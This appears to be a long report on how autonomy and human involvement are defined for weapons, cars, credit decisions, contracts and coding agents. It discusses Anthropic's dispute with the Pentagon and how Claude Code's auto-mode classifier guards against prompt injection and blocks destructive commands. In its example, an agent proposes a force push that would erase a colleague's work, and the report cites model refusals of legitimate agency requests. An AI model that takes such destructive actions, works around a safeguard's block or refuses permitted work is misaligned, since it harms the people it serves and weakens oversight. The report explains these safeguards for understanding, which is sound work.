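A semi-autonomous weapon may still, by itself, find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, control when it fires and steer itself through the last part of its flight. Even a "fire and forget" missile, which homes in on its target after launch, can count as semi-autonomous. On Feng and colleagues' scale of user roles, the operator of such a missile would be a level 5 observer during the flight, with no off switch.

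The definitions also differ in that a weapon is autonomous if it *can* select targets, but semi-autonomous if it is *intended* to attack only what an operator has selected. Read literally, both definitions cover a drone that can select targets but that its crew always aims by hand.

The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when it came out, referred to "a human operator". The 2023 text has only "an operator", but its glossary defines an operator as a person.

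### What follows from the label

Most autonomous weapons need approval twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before formal development. Before the military puts it into operational use, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

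These officials check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and that its design accounts for risks to non-targets. Before operational use, tests must also show that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it doesn't behave as intended. An approved weapon may need a new review if its algorithms, intended targets or environment change substantially. Similarly, Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificates would lapse when an agent gets a new tool.

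A semi-autonomous weapon skips the senior review if nobody intends it to have an autonomous mode. The Department of Defense also exempts some autonomous weapons, provided their targets are equipment and not people:

- operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board, against sudden or overwhelming attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on deployment;
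- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, which would include some kinds of jamming.

A ship's gun that picks out and shoots down incoming missiles is therefore autonomous but exempt, as long as a sailor can stop it. A drone that searches for missile launchers and destroys them by itself needs both approvals. One likely reason for the exemption is that a sailor who had to choose each target might be too slow to stop a volley of missiles.

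Exempt weapons still go through realistic testing and legal review, and their operators need training. Officials are supposed to document why the exemption applies. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for any weapon if there is an urgent military need.

The directive excludes some systems, including mines, unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system. So it does not cover an AI agent that breaks into an enemy's network, however little supervision the agent has.

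A language model that suggests targets to a headquarters is harder to classify. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* finds it unclear where the definitions would place "agentic warfare", the company Scale AI's term for AI systems that plan and carry out military actions over several steps. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US campaign against Iran. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, though many people may have shared the work. If an operator approves each target on a list that a model drew up, the missiles that hit those targets are semi-autonomous by definition, even if the operator barely looked at the list.

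### Targets that scatter and drones that could act alone

The directive's glossary defines a "specific target group" as a discrete group, such as one particular formation of tanks, and excludes a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. Just Security uses an example to show how unclear the phrase is. Reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks, and a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack it. By the time the drones arrive twenty minutes later, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The definition leaves unclear whether the drones may now hunt the tanks one by one.

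If something has tracked each tank since the commander chose the formation, there is a good case for saying yes, because the drones will attack exactly the vehicles she selected. If not, the drones must work out which tanks in the area belonged to the formation, which looks very much like selecting targets. In practice, they might attack any tank of the right type within a few kilometres. Just Security adds that it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the drones then broke the laws of war.

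Another of the directive's rules partly addresses this problem. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the limits its commander intended must end the attack or get more input from an operator. Safin and Balta call this kind of stop an escalation, so it works only if the drones detect that the situation has changed. Asking the operator also requires a working radio link, which the enemy may be jamming.

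Homing missiles raise a milder version of the problem. Missiles that lock on after launch count as semi-autonomous if they rely on tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the chosen target. A missile fired at a lone warship on the open sea easily fits this description, but the same missile might not if it were fired into a crowded strait.

The US company Anduril's Altius drones are hard to classify for a different reason, because they can do more than their operators reportedly let them. They can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a swarm, and Anduril has marketed them as having an "operator on the loop". But in a 2023 interview that Just Security cites, the company's chief executive said that an operator must decide whether to attack each target. The drones could plausibly count as autonomous, though their crews seem to use them as semi-autonomous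 weapons.

Whether such a drone needs the senior review depends on its intended use as well as its technical capacity. If anyone intends it to have an autonomous mode, it needs both approvals, unless another exemption applies, even if its crews never switch that mode on. If nobody intends it to have one, it is exempt, even if its software could select targets.

A practical argument for this rule is that, as software improves, more drones will be able to select targets, and a test of capacity alone would classify many as autonomous even though people always aim them. But the rule also makes the boundary easy to cross. The directive forbids commanders to use a weapon outside its category without new approval, so for a drone like the Altius the limit may be little more than an order. An order is still stronger than an instruction in a model's prompt, because a commander who disobeys can be punished.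 The order doesn't restrict the drone itself, which could attack without human approval as soon as someone changed the setting.

Other armies may not respect the intended use. The Turkish company STM says its Kargu-2 drone is meant for strikes that a human operator carries out. A 2021 United Nations report described the drone's use in Libya against convoys and retreating forces, without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted fully autonomously, which STM disputes.

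### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Every weapon covered by the directive, whatever its category, must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive doesn't define the phrase. Just Security cites a 2016 statement in which US diplomats at the United Nations called the vagueness deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. For example, a crew with seconds to stop a missile has less time to deliberate than officers planning a strike for next week.

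The phrase does not require a person in the loop. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding where, when and for how long to deploy a weapon that picks its own targets. In 2026, a Defense Department official told NOTUS that, according to the directive, an operator "has always been in the loop" whenever the military uses autonomous capabilities. The published text doesn't support this, because it defines weapons that select and attack targets without further human input and sets out how officials can approve them.

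The directive also does not ban any type of weapon. When the 2023 version came out, an official told Breaking Defense (2023) that it does not "prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the clearer review process was "meant to give a green light" to commanders and project managers. Just Security found no reports that the United States has deployed offensive fully autonomous weapons, but it also found no direct Pentagon statement ruling this out.

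### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its suppliers, fought publicly over who may allow fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, under a usage policy that prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". It wanted a new clause allowing it to use Claude "for all lawful uses". The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop those two prohibitions.

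Neither wording uses the directive's categories. The phrase "lethal autonomous warfare" alone doesn't make clear whether it includes a supervised gun that shoots down missiles. "All lawful uses" would let the law set the limit, and the directive is only department policy, which the department can rewrite or waive.

Anthropic's main argument about weapons was that Claude wasn't reliable enough. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the limits were based on how the models behave and fail, not on doubts about the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. The company also said giving up the limits would contradict its values. It accepted that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help move the Pentagon's work to another supplier if necessary.

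Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. This is the Pentagon's best argument, because a company that had to approve exceptions during a battle would effectively be part of the chain of command. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

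The Pentagon could also have pointed out that its own directive requires AI in weapons to be reliable in tests, so a weapon built around a model that makes too many mistakes should fail the senior review. But that would have reassured Anthropic only if it trusted the review to stay in place and to apply to the weapon in question.

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. It refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" and barred military contractors from doing business with it. One of the laws he relied on defines such a risk as the danger that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system.

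Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and denied it due process. She also found no good basis for the supply chain designation. Days before announcing the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use a different law to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which would have implied that the company was essential to national security. The day after the designation was signed, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin noted that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

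Her ruling also describes how little Anthropic could do to enforce its limits. Once the Pentagon has deployed a model, the company can't access it, change it or shut it down, and it can't see what users type. Claude Gov has a monitor that records risk scores, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The usage policy was "a purely contractual limit". If someone at the Pentagon had used Claude in an autonomous weapon, Anthropic might never have found out.

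Anthropic lost the other case, which concerned a parallel designation under a different law. The appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

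Lin's findings make a remote shutdown by Anthropic look very unlikely, but a model can also refuse a task because of its training. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, before Anthropic and its partners addressed the problem. A similar refusal during a military operation could do serious harm. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before use, which should catch many such refusals but probably not all. Still, the risk of refusal is a weak reason to single out Anthropic, since the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

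Supporters of the Pentagon object to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues for the America First Policy Institute that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" this creates. On the other side, Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, reports that 17 former national security officials urged the Washington court to reconsider its ruling, which they argued would "threaten all defense contractors". They also objected that the Pentagon had not considered the specific risks of the two capabilities Anthropic refused to provide.

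The case is still open. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear it, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The two rulings so far are about how the government may treat a supplier, and neither settles whether Claude could safely control a weapon.

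### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026, while the lawsuits were under way, Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, the memorandum also directs agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. A supplier in Anthropic's position would therefore risk more by insisting on its own limits.

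The memorandum's stated aim is to "responsibly accelerate the use of AI" in intelligence and warfare. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on AI may be out of date within six months, and that the United States has to be able to respond to what its adversaries build. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, feared that the Pentagon would move too fast, and said taking people out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. The privacy group EPIC wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

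Michael Horowitz, the former official who oversaw the 2023 update, was less worried about a rewrite because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress should put the human role in decisions to use force into law. A Senate defence bill would partly do this by forbidding the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but like the directive, it doesn't define what that judgement involves.

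The Pentagon's deadline passed in early September. As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have published a new text, so weapons makers and their critics still have the 2023 definitions to work from.

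## Civil law and regulation: when the wording decides duties and defences

In civil law, human involvement can affect what a seller may say in an advertisement, whether someone can challenge a decision about them, and who pays for a mistake. No single definition of human involvement covers all three.

The owner of the small firm could meet all three problems in one week. Her bank's agent refuses her a personal loan, and her own purchasing agent orders 500 litres of white paint when she told it to buy 50. Suppose the companies that sold these agents called the bank's "semi-autonomous" and hers "fully autonomous". The labels could matter a good deal in a complaint about the advertising, but they would matter little in a dispute over the loan and almost not at all in the paint shop's claim for payment.

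### Driving levels and the names of cars

The car industry has had an agreed scale for years. SAE International, an engineers' association that writes vehicle standards, sets it out in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known to engineers as J3016. The duties in the right-hand column below follow a chart in SAE Update's *Driver distraction a major concern in semi-automated driving* (2022).

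| Level | Name | What the feature does | What the person in the driver's seat must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Gives warnings and momentary help | Drive |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers, or controls speed | Drive, and supervise constantly |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Drive, and supervise constantly |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Drives under limited conditions | Take over on request |
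| 4 | High driving automation | Drives under limited conditions | Nothing while the feature is on |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Drives everywhere | Nothing |

The important boundary for the driver is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 she is still driving, even with her feet off the pedals and her hands off the wheel. At Level 4 and above, the car brings itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong, so she can sleep.

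These duties come from the feature's design, so a person who neglects them doesn't change its level. A Level 3 user who falls asleep still has to take over. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it intended the feature to do, because SAE International saw no practical way to write a set of tests that would determine it. This casts doubt on the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose, which rely on such tests, although an office agent may be easier to test than a car on open roads.

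The level also doesn't specify where the car can drive. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car that can handle traffic and rain is much harder to build. An accurate description must therefore include both the level and the conditions the feature can handle, much as a description of an agent must include both its autonomy and its authority.

SAE International advises against the words "autonomous" and "self-driving", partly because people apply them to anything from a car with no driver to one that does any part of the driving. It also rejects half-levels such as 2.5, so its scale has no obvious place for "semi-autonomous".

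Tesla used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" for driver-assistance features that need constant supervision. From May 2021, its marketing described a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) filed accusations against the company in November 2023. After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found the names misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The department accepted the findings that December but reduced the penalty, according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect.

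Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the two names since 2014 and 2016. The judge found that the names followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", as quoted in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026).

Some evidence suggests that a name alone affects what drivers believe. For *What's in a Name?* (2020), Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety surveyed more than 2,000 US drivers about five Level 2 systems, giving them the names but not the carmakers. For "Autopilot", 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 per cent or fewer for each of the other names. One of those was General Motors' Super Cruise, which was designed for hands-free driving on some roads, so names can also make people too cautious. The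 survey didn't observe anyone driving.

Another 2020 experiment, for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, used a real car. Ninety people learned about the same Level 2 system. One group was told it was called "AutonoDrive" and got a briefing that stressed its abilities, while the other was told it was called "DriveAssist" and got a briefing that stressed its limits. The AutonoDrive group was more likely to overestimate the system. Because both the name and the briefing differed, the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the name.

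Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and kept its licences, as the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed on 17 February. It had already renamed its other driver-assistance product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", but it also sued to overturn the DMV's order. Konnath (2026), in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*, reports that Tesla called the order "deeply flawed", and Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* adds that Tesla disputes what the DMV proved about consumers.

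In October 2026, Tesla began to back away from the "Full Self-Driving" name in Europe too, to help it get approval there, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). The same month, a federal appeals court threw out an order letting California drivers sue Tesla as a group, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court found no proof that all the drivers had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The ruling leaves open whether the statement was false. The drivers have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

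If the owner complained that her purchasing agent was not "fully autonomous", she would have a harder case to make than the DMV had against Tesla. General consumer law forbids misleading advertising of software as well as cars, but she would have to show what the phrase promised. The DMV could point out that Tesla's cars needed a driver's supervision, whereas a seller of AI agents could choose whichever of the Hugging Face and Washington scales classed its product as fully autonomous.

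### Why a token reviewer doesn't count

The bank's refusal instead raises an issue under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

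A bank may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the customer, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. In each case the bank needs safeguards, which include letting her give her view, contest the result and have a person intervene. It must also give her meaningful information about the logic involved.

Because of the word "solely", companies could try to avoid all this by having a clerk sign each refusal and arguing that a person made the decision.

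The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), rejected one version of this argument in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender turned down a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and outlined its method but kept the weightings secret. It added that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions.

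In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation. SCHUFA produced that result automatically, so the "solely" condition was also met. As for the effect on OQ, the German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU concluded that a score with "a determining role" in granting credit is itself an automated decision, even though another company sends the refusal.

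The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, and the lender couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The judges also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which a company can break even if no customer complains.

The ruling does not specify how often a lender must follow a score before the score's role becomes "determining". It also concerned two separate companies, whereas the owner's bank runs both the agent and the review. A court would therefore probably look more closely at what the reviewer does.

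European data protection authorities stated in their 2018 guidelines that a company can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and has to consider all the relevant data. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic.

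This follows from the rule's purpose. Article 22 exists because automated assessments can be wrong or discriminatory, and a person who never changes the result does not reduce those risks.

Suppose one loan officer at the owner's bank handles 400 of the agent's refusals in an eight-hour day, which gives her 72 seconds for each, and overturns two. That low rate proves little by itself, because she may be approving refusals without checking them or carefully reviewing a very good agent. The bank could find out by slipping in some applications that the agent had wrongly refused and counting how many she caught.

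If the officer reviews the refusal attentively enough for her involvement to be meaningful, the decision is no longer solely automated. The owner may then get a better decision, but she gets less of an explanation and loses the special rights that Article 22 would have given her, including the right to have a person reconsider the refusal.

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so a decision with a token human reviewer can still qualify. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The government can make regulations on which kinds of involvement count.

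The answer matters less in the UK than in the EU, though. The act replaced the general prohibition with permission to automate significant decisions, as long as the company tells people about them and lets them comment, contest the outcome and ask for human intervention. A British bank that failed the test on an ordinary loan would have to provide these safeguards, but would not need one of the EU's three exceptions. The act keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records.

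### What an overseer must be able to do

The EU's AI Act approaches oversight from the design of the system. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include most AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, and applies whether or not the final decision is solely automated. Developers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
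- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the act calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

Another article requires the bank to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to approve each loan. The bank could let its agent decide alone and have staff monitor the results, although Article 22 of the GDPR would then apply to the refusals.

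Some of these powers suit an agent better than others. A stop button helps if the agent spends an hour gathering documents, but if the agent refuses a loan in four seconds, the overseer needs the power to reverse the refusal. Staying aware of automation bias is also a weak requirement, because a tired officer can know about the bias and still approve the agent's decision.

None of this binds the bank yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery. From December 2027, the owner should also have a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a refusal, even if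 an attentive loan officer made the final decision. That right would fill much of the gap that Article 22 leaves.

The purchasing agent that ordered too much paint probably isn't high-risk, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to it. If the owner wants a stop button, she has to choose a product that has one.

### Who pays for the paint

Reviewers matter much less in contract law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law under which two "electronic agents" can make a contract with each other. California's version, as published by FindLaw, applies "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the agents did or the terms they agreed. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* has the same wording. So if the owner lives in either state, she can't cancel the order merely because she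 was asleep when her agent placed it.

The shop still has to connect the order to her. The federal E-SIGN Act, as reproduced by Justia, protects contracts made by electronic agents as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* explains that, under the uniform act, a business can prove this link in any way, including through its security procedures. An order from the owner's password-protected account would be strong evidence.

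Her best argument is that she told the agent to buy 50 litres. Lawyers distinguish actual authority, which is what she allowed, from apparent authority, which is what the shop could reasonably believe she had allowed. The conference slides *Delegating to Machines* apply this to AI agents and note that a merchant may infer authority from the user's authenticated account. The shop never saw her instruction, and unless 500 litres was an absurd order for a firm like hers, it had no reason to doubt the agent. A spending limit on the payment credential would have protected her better than the instruction did, because the payment would have failed.

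The uniform act also lets people avoid the effects of some mistakes, but its rule fits the owner's case badly. It covers an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and gets no chance to correct it, such as a customer who types an extra zero into a shop's order form that has no confirmation page. The owner typed the right number and her own agent made the error, so she would have to persuade a court to extend the rule.

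The drafters of the uniform act had simpler machines in mind. Under the official commentary, according to TinyFish's *The Load-Bearing Word*, the buyer's intention lies in "the programing and use of the machine", as with systems that reorder stock when it runs low. The owner of such a system would have set the quantity. The commentary also anticipates programs that act "autonomously, and not just automatically", but leaves courts to decide how the law should treat them. So far, judges seem inclined to focus on the user rather than the software. Forkast reports that in Amazon's suit against Perplexity over a shopping assistant, an appeals panel called the assistant "a tool, not a person".

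None of this would matter much if the agent had only filled the shopping basket and waited for the owner's approval. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* treats that as ordinary online contracting, because the user still has to approve the purchase. The owner would have had a chance to notice the extra zero, and her excuse for missing it would be much weaker.

### Blaming the agent

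After paying the shop, the owner might try to recover the money from the company that developed her agent. If she sues in California, the company can't argue that the agent "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which was enacted through Assembly Bill 316 and took effect in January 2026, bars that defence for anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI system.

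Legislators acted even though the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant using the defence successfully. It described one failed attempt, by Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees.

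Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that courts might read the bill as banning any evidence about an AI system, including evidence on what caused the harm. The final text addresses this by expressly allowing other defences, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The developer could therefore argue that the owner gave a confusing instruction, or that nobody could have foreseen an agent multiplying an order by ten. The second argument comes close to the forbidden defence, and courts will have to distinguish the two. The developer might also cite a clause in its terms of service that limits what it has to pay.

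The law defines AI as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and applies the same rule whether a system is fully or semi-autonomous. It doesn't create any new liability, so the owner still has to prove the rest of her case. It could also be used against her, because it covers people who use AI. If her agent damaged a supplier's records, she couldn't defend herself by blaming the agent.

The bank couldn't blame its agent for an unlawful refusal either. But a borrower who suspects discrimination would still have to find evidence of it, and AB 316 doesn't help her get any.

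According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the federal SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would go further than AB 316, which only removes a defence, because it would give some victims a claim. The supplier whose records were damaged looks like a third party, but the owner, who chose the agent and agreed to its terms, may not be. As of early December 2026, the draft is not law, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

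Another draft on a similar subject, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, deals with the right to delegate and would not decide who pays for what an agent buys. His office's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) describes a framework in which people could designate "custodial user agents". Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* presents the draft as an attempt to let independent agents work for users against the power of large platforms.

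### Should the law depend on a person taking part?

The best argument for requiring a human decision-maker is that a person can use information the agent never received. A shop owner's income may have fallen last year because a flood closed her shop, and a loan officer who hears this can reconsider. The officer can also explain the decision to her. For the owner, talking to someone who can change the result is worth far more than a right to sue over it.

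The main objection is that companies will hire the cheapest person who satisfies the rule. Even with a well-drafted test of meaningful involvement, regulators have to find out what happened in thousands of quick reviews, mostly from records the company keeps. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that people can't reliably provide the oversight they require. He also warned that the appearance of oversight makes it easier to adopt bad systems. He proposed instead that agencies be required to show, before using an algorithm, that it is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works.

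A reviewer can also take the blame for an outcome she has little control over. Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A loan officer with 72 seconds per application is in this position because her name is on the refusal.

Rules like AB 316 and the uniform act avoid these problems because adding a reviewer doesn't change who is responsible. They also let the developer and the user choose the least expensive way to prevent mistakes, which for the paint order might be a spending limit. But they work after the mistake, and mostly through money. That is good enough for the paint order, where the owner chose the agent, can see the mistake and knows what it cost her. A loan applicant didn't choose the bank's agent and may never learn that it got her income wrong, so she has a much greater need for a person who can check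 the refusal and a rule that requires the bank to provide one.

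## Claude Code: from approving each action to an automated check

A coding agent can stop a hundred times a day to ask a programmer to approve a command, and the right answer is nearly always yes. Claude Code used to ask by default before changing any file or running any command. In March 2026 Anthropic added "auto mode", in which a second model reviews the agent's actions instead of the user, and in August it made this the default on most of its subscription plans. Anthropic defended the change with an experiment in which people and the software reviewed the same dangerous commands.

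### The permission modes

Claude Code usually runs on the user's computer, where it can read and change files, run programs and use the network. The permission mode determines which of these it does without asking. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes six modes.

| Mode | What runs without asking | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading project files; read-only commands | The user approves or rejects each action |
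| Accept edits | Also edits in the project folder, and common file commands such as moving and deleting | The user approves or rejects each action |
| Plan | Reading and exploring | No edits until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Reading; edits in the project folder | A classifier, here a model that answers "allow" or "block", decides |
| Don't ask | Whatever Manual mode or the user's rules already allow | Claude Code refuses it |
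| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | A few prompts remain, for example before deleting the home folder |

Users can add their own rules. An allow rule such as `Bash(npm test)` lets the agent run the project's tests without asking. An ask rule requires the user's approval, and a deny rule blocks a command in every mode, including bypass. Anthropic notes that Claude Code itself enforces these rules, regardless of the instructions in the prompt.

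An allow rule can permit much more than it appears to. For example, `Bash(python:*)` approves in advance every command that starts with "python", and a Python program can delete files or send them anywhere. Many users have written such rules to avoid approval prompts. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) rates Claude Code's autonomy from level 1 to level 4, depending on the mode.

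The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, presents auto mode as a "middle path" between approving every action and skipping the checks. Anthropic still advised people to use it in isolated environments. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. More recent versions start in auto mode on every plan when used interactively in a terminal or in VS Code. Sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health privacy law.

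### One command, step by step

The programmer whose shop charges tax twice tells Claude Code to fix the bug and update her pull request, the proposed change that her colleagues will review. Claude edits three files in the project folder. Nothing reviews these edits as Claude makes them, because she can inspect and undo them later through version control. Claude then tries to upload the fix, but the server rejects it because a colleague has since added a change to the same branch. Claude proposes `git push --force`, which would upload the fix and erase the colleague's change.

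Claude Code first compares the command with the programmer's rules. A deny rule against force pushes would stop it, an ask rule would bring up a prompt, and an allow rule for this exact command would let it run unreviewed. She has no matching rule, so Claude Code checks whether the command only reads something or edits a file in the project. The command does neither, so Claude Code sends it to the classifier.

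The classifier receives the programmer's messages, the project's standing instructions and the actions Claude has taken, apart from simple lookups. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, the classifier doesn't receive Claude's explanations, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the results of Claude's tools, because a file or web page might contain a prompt injection. A separate probe scans those results before Claude reads them and adds a warning if something looks suspicious.

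The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a one-word answer, under instructions to err towards blocking. It reasons about the command at length only if that answer is "block". Here, it blocks the command because force pushes are on Anthropic's default list of things to block, and the programmer's request for an updated pull request doesn't authorise erasing a colleague's work.

Claude receives the refusal as if it were the command's output, usually with the name of the rule that applied, and an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. Claude can download the colleague's change, combine it with the fix and push normally, which the default rules allow. Claude Code notifies the programmer of the block, but she doesn't have to do anything.

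If she does want to erase the change, she has to name the branch when she tells Claude it can force-push, and her approval then covers that one push. She can also approve the command from a list of recently blocked actions.

If the classifier blocks Claude's commands three times in a row, or twenty times in one session, auto mode pauses and the manual prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt. A run started from a script, with nobody at the keyboard, usually has no prompt to return to. In March, such a run ended when it reached either limit. Now the blocked action doesn't run, but Claude can keep working even after reaching the limit.

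The programmer can also set limits in conversation. If she writes "don't push until I've reviewed it", the classifier treats this as a reason to block pushes that it would otherwise allow. This is stronger than an instruction to the agent alone, but weaker than a permission, because the classifier has to find the sentence in the transcript every time, and the sentence may disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

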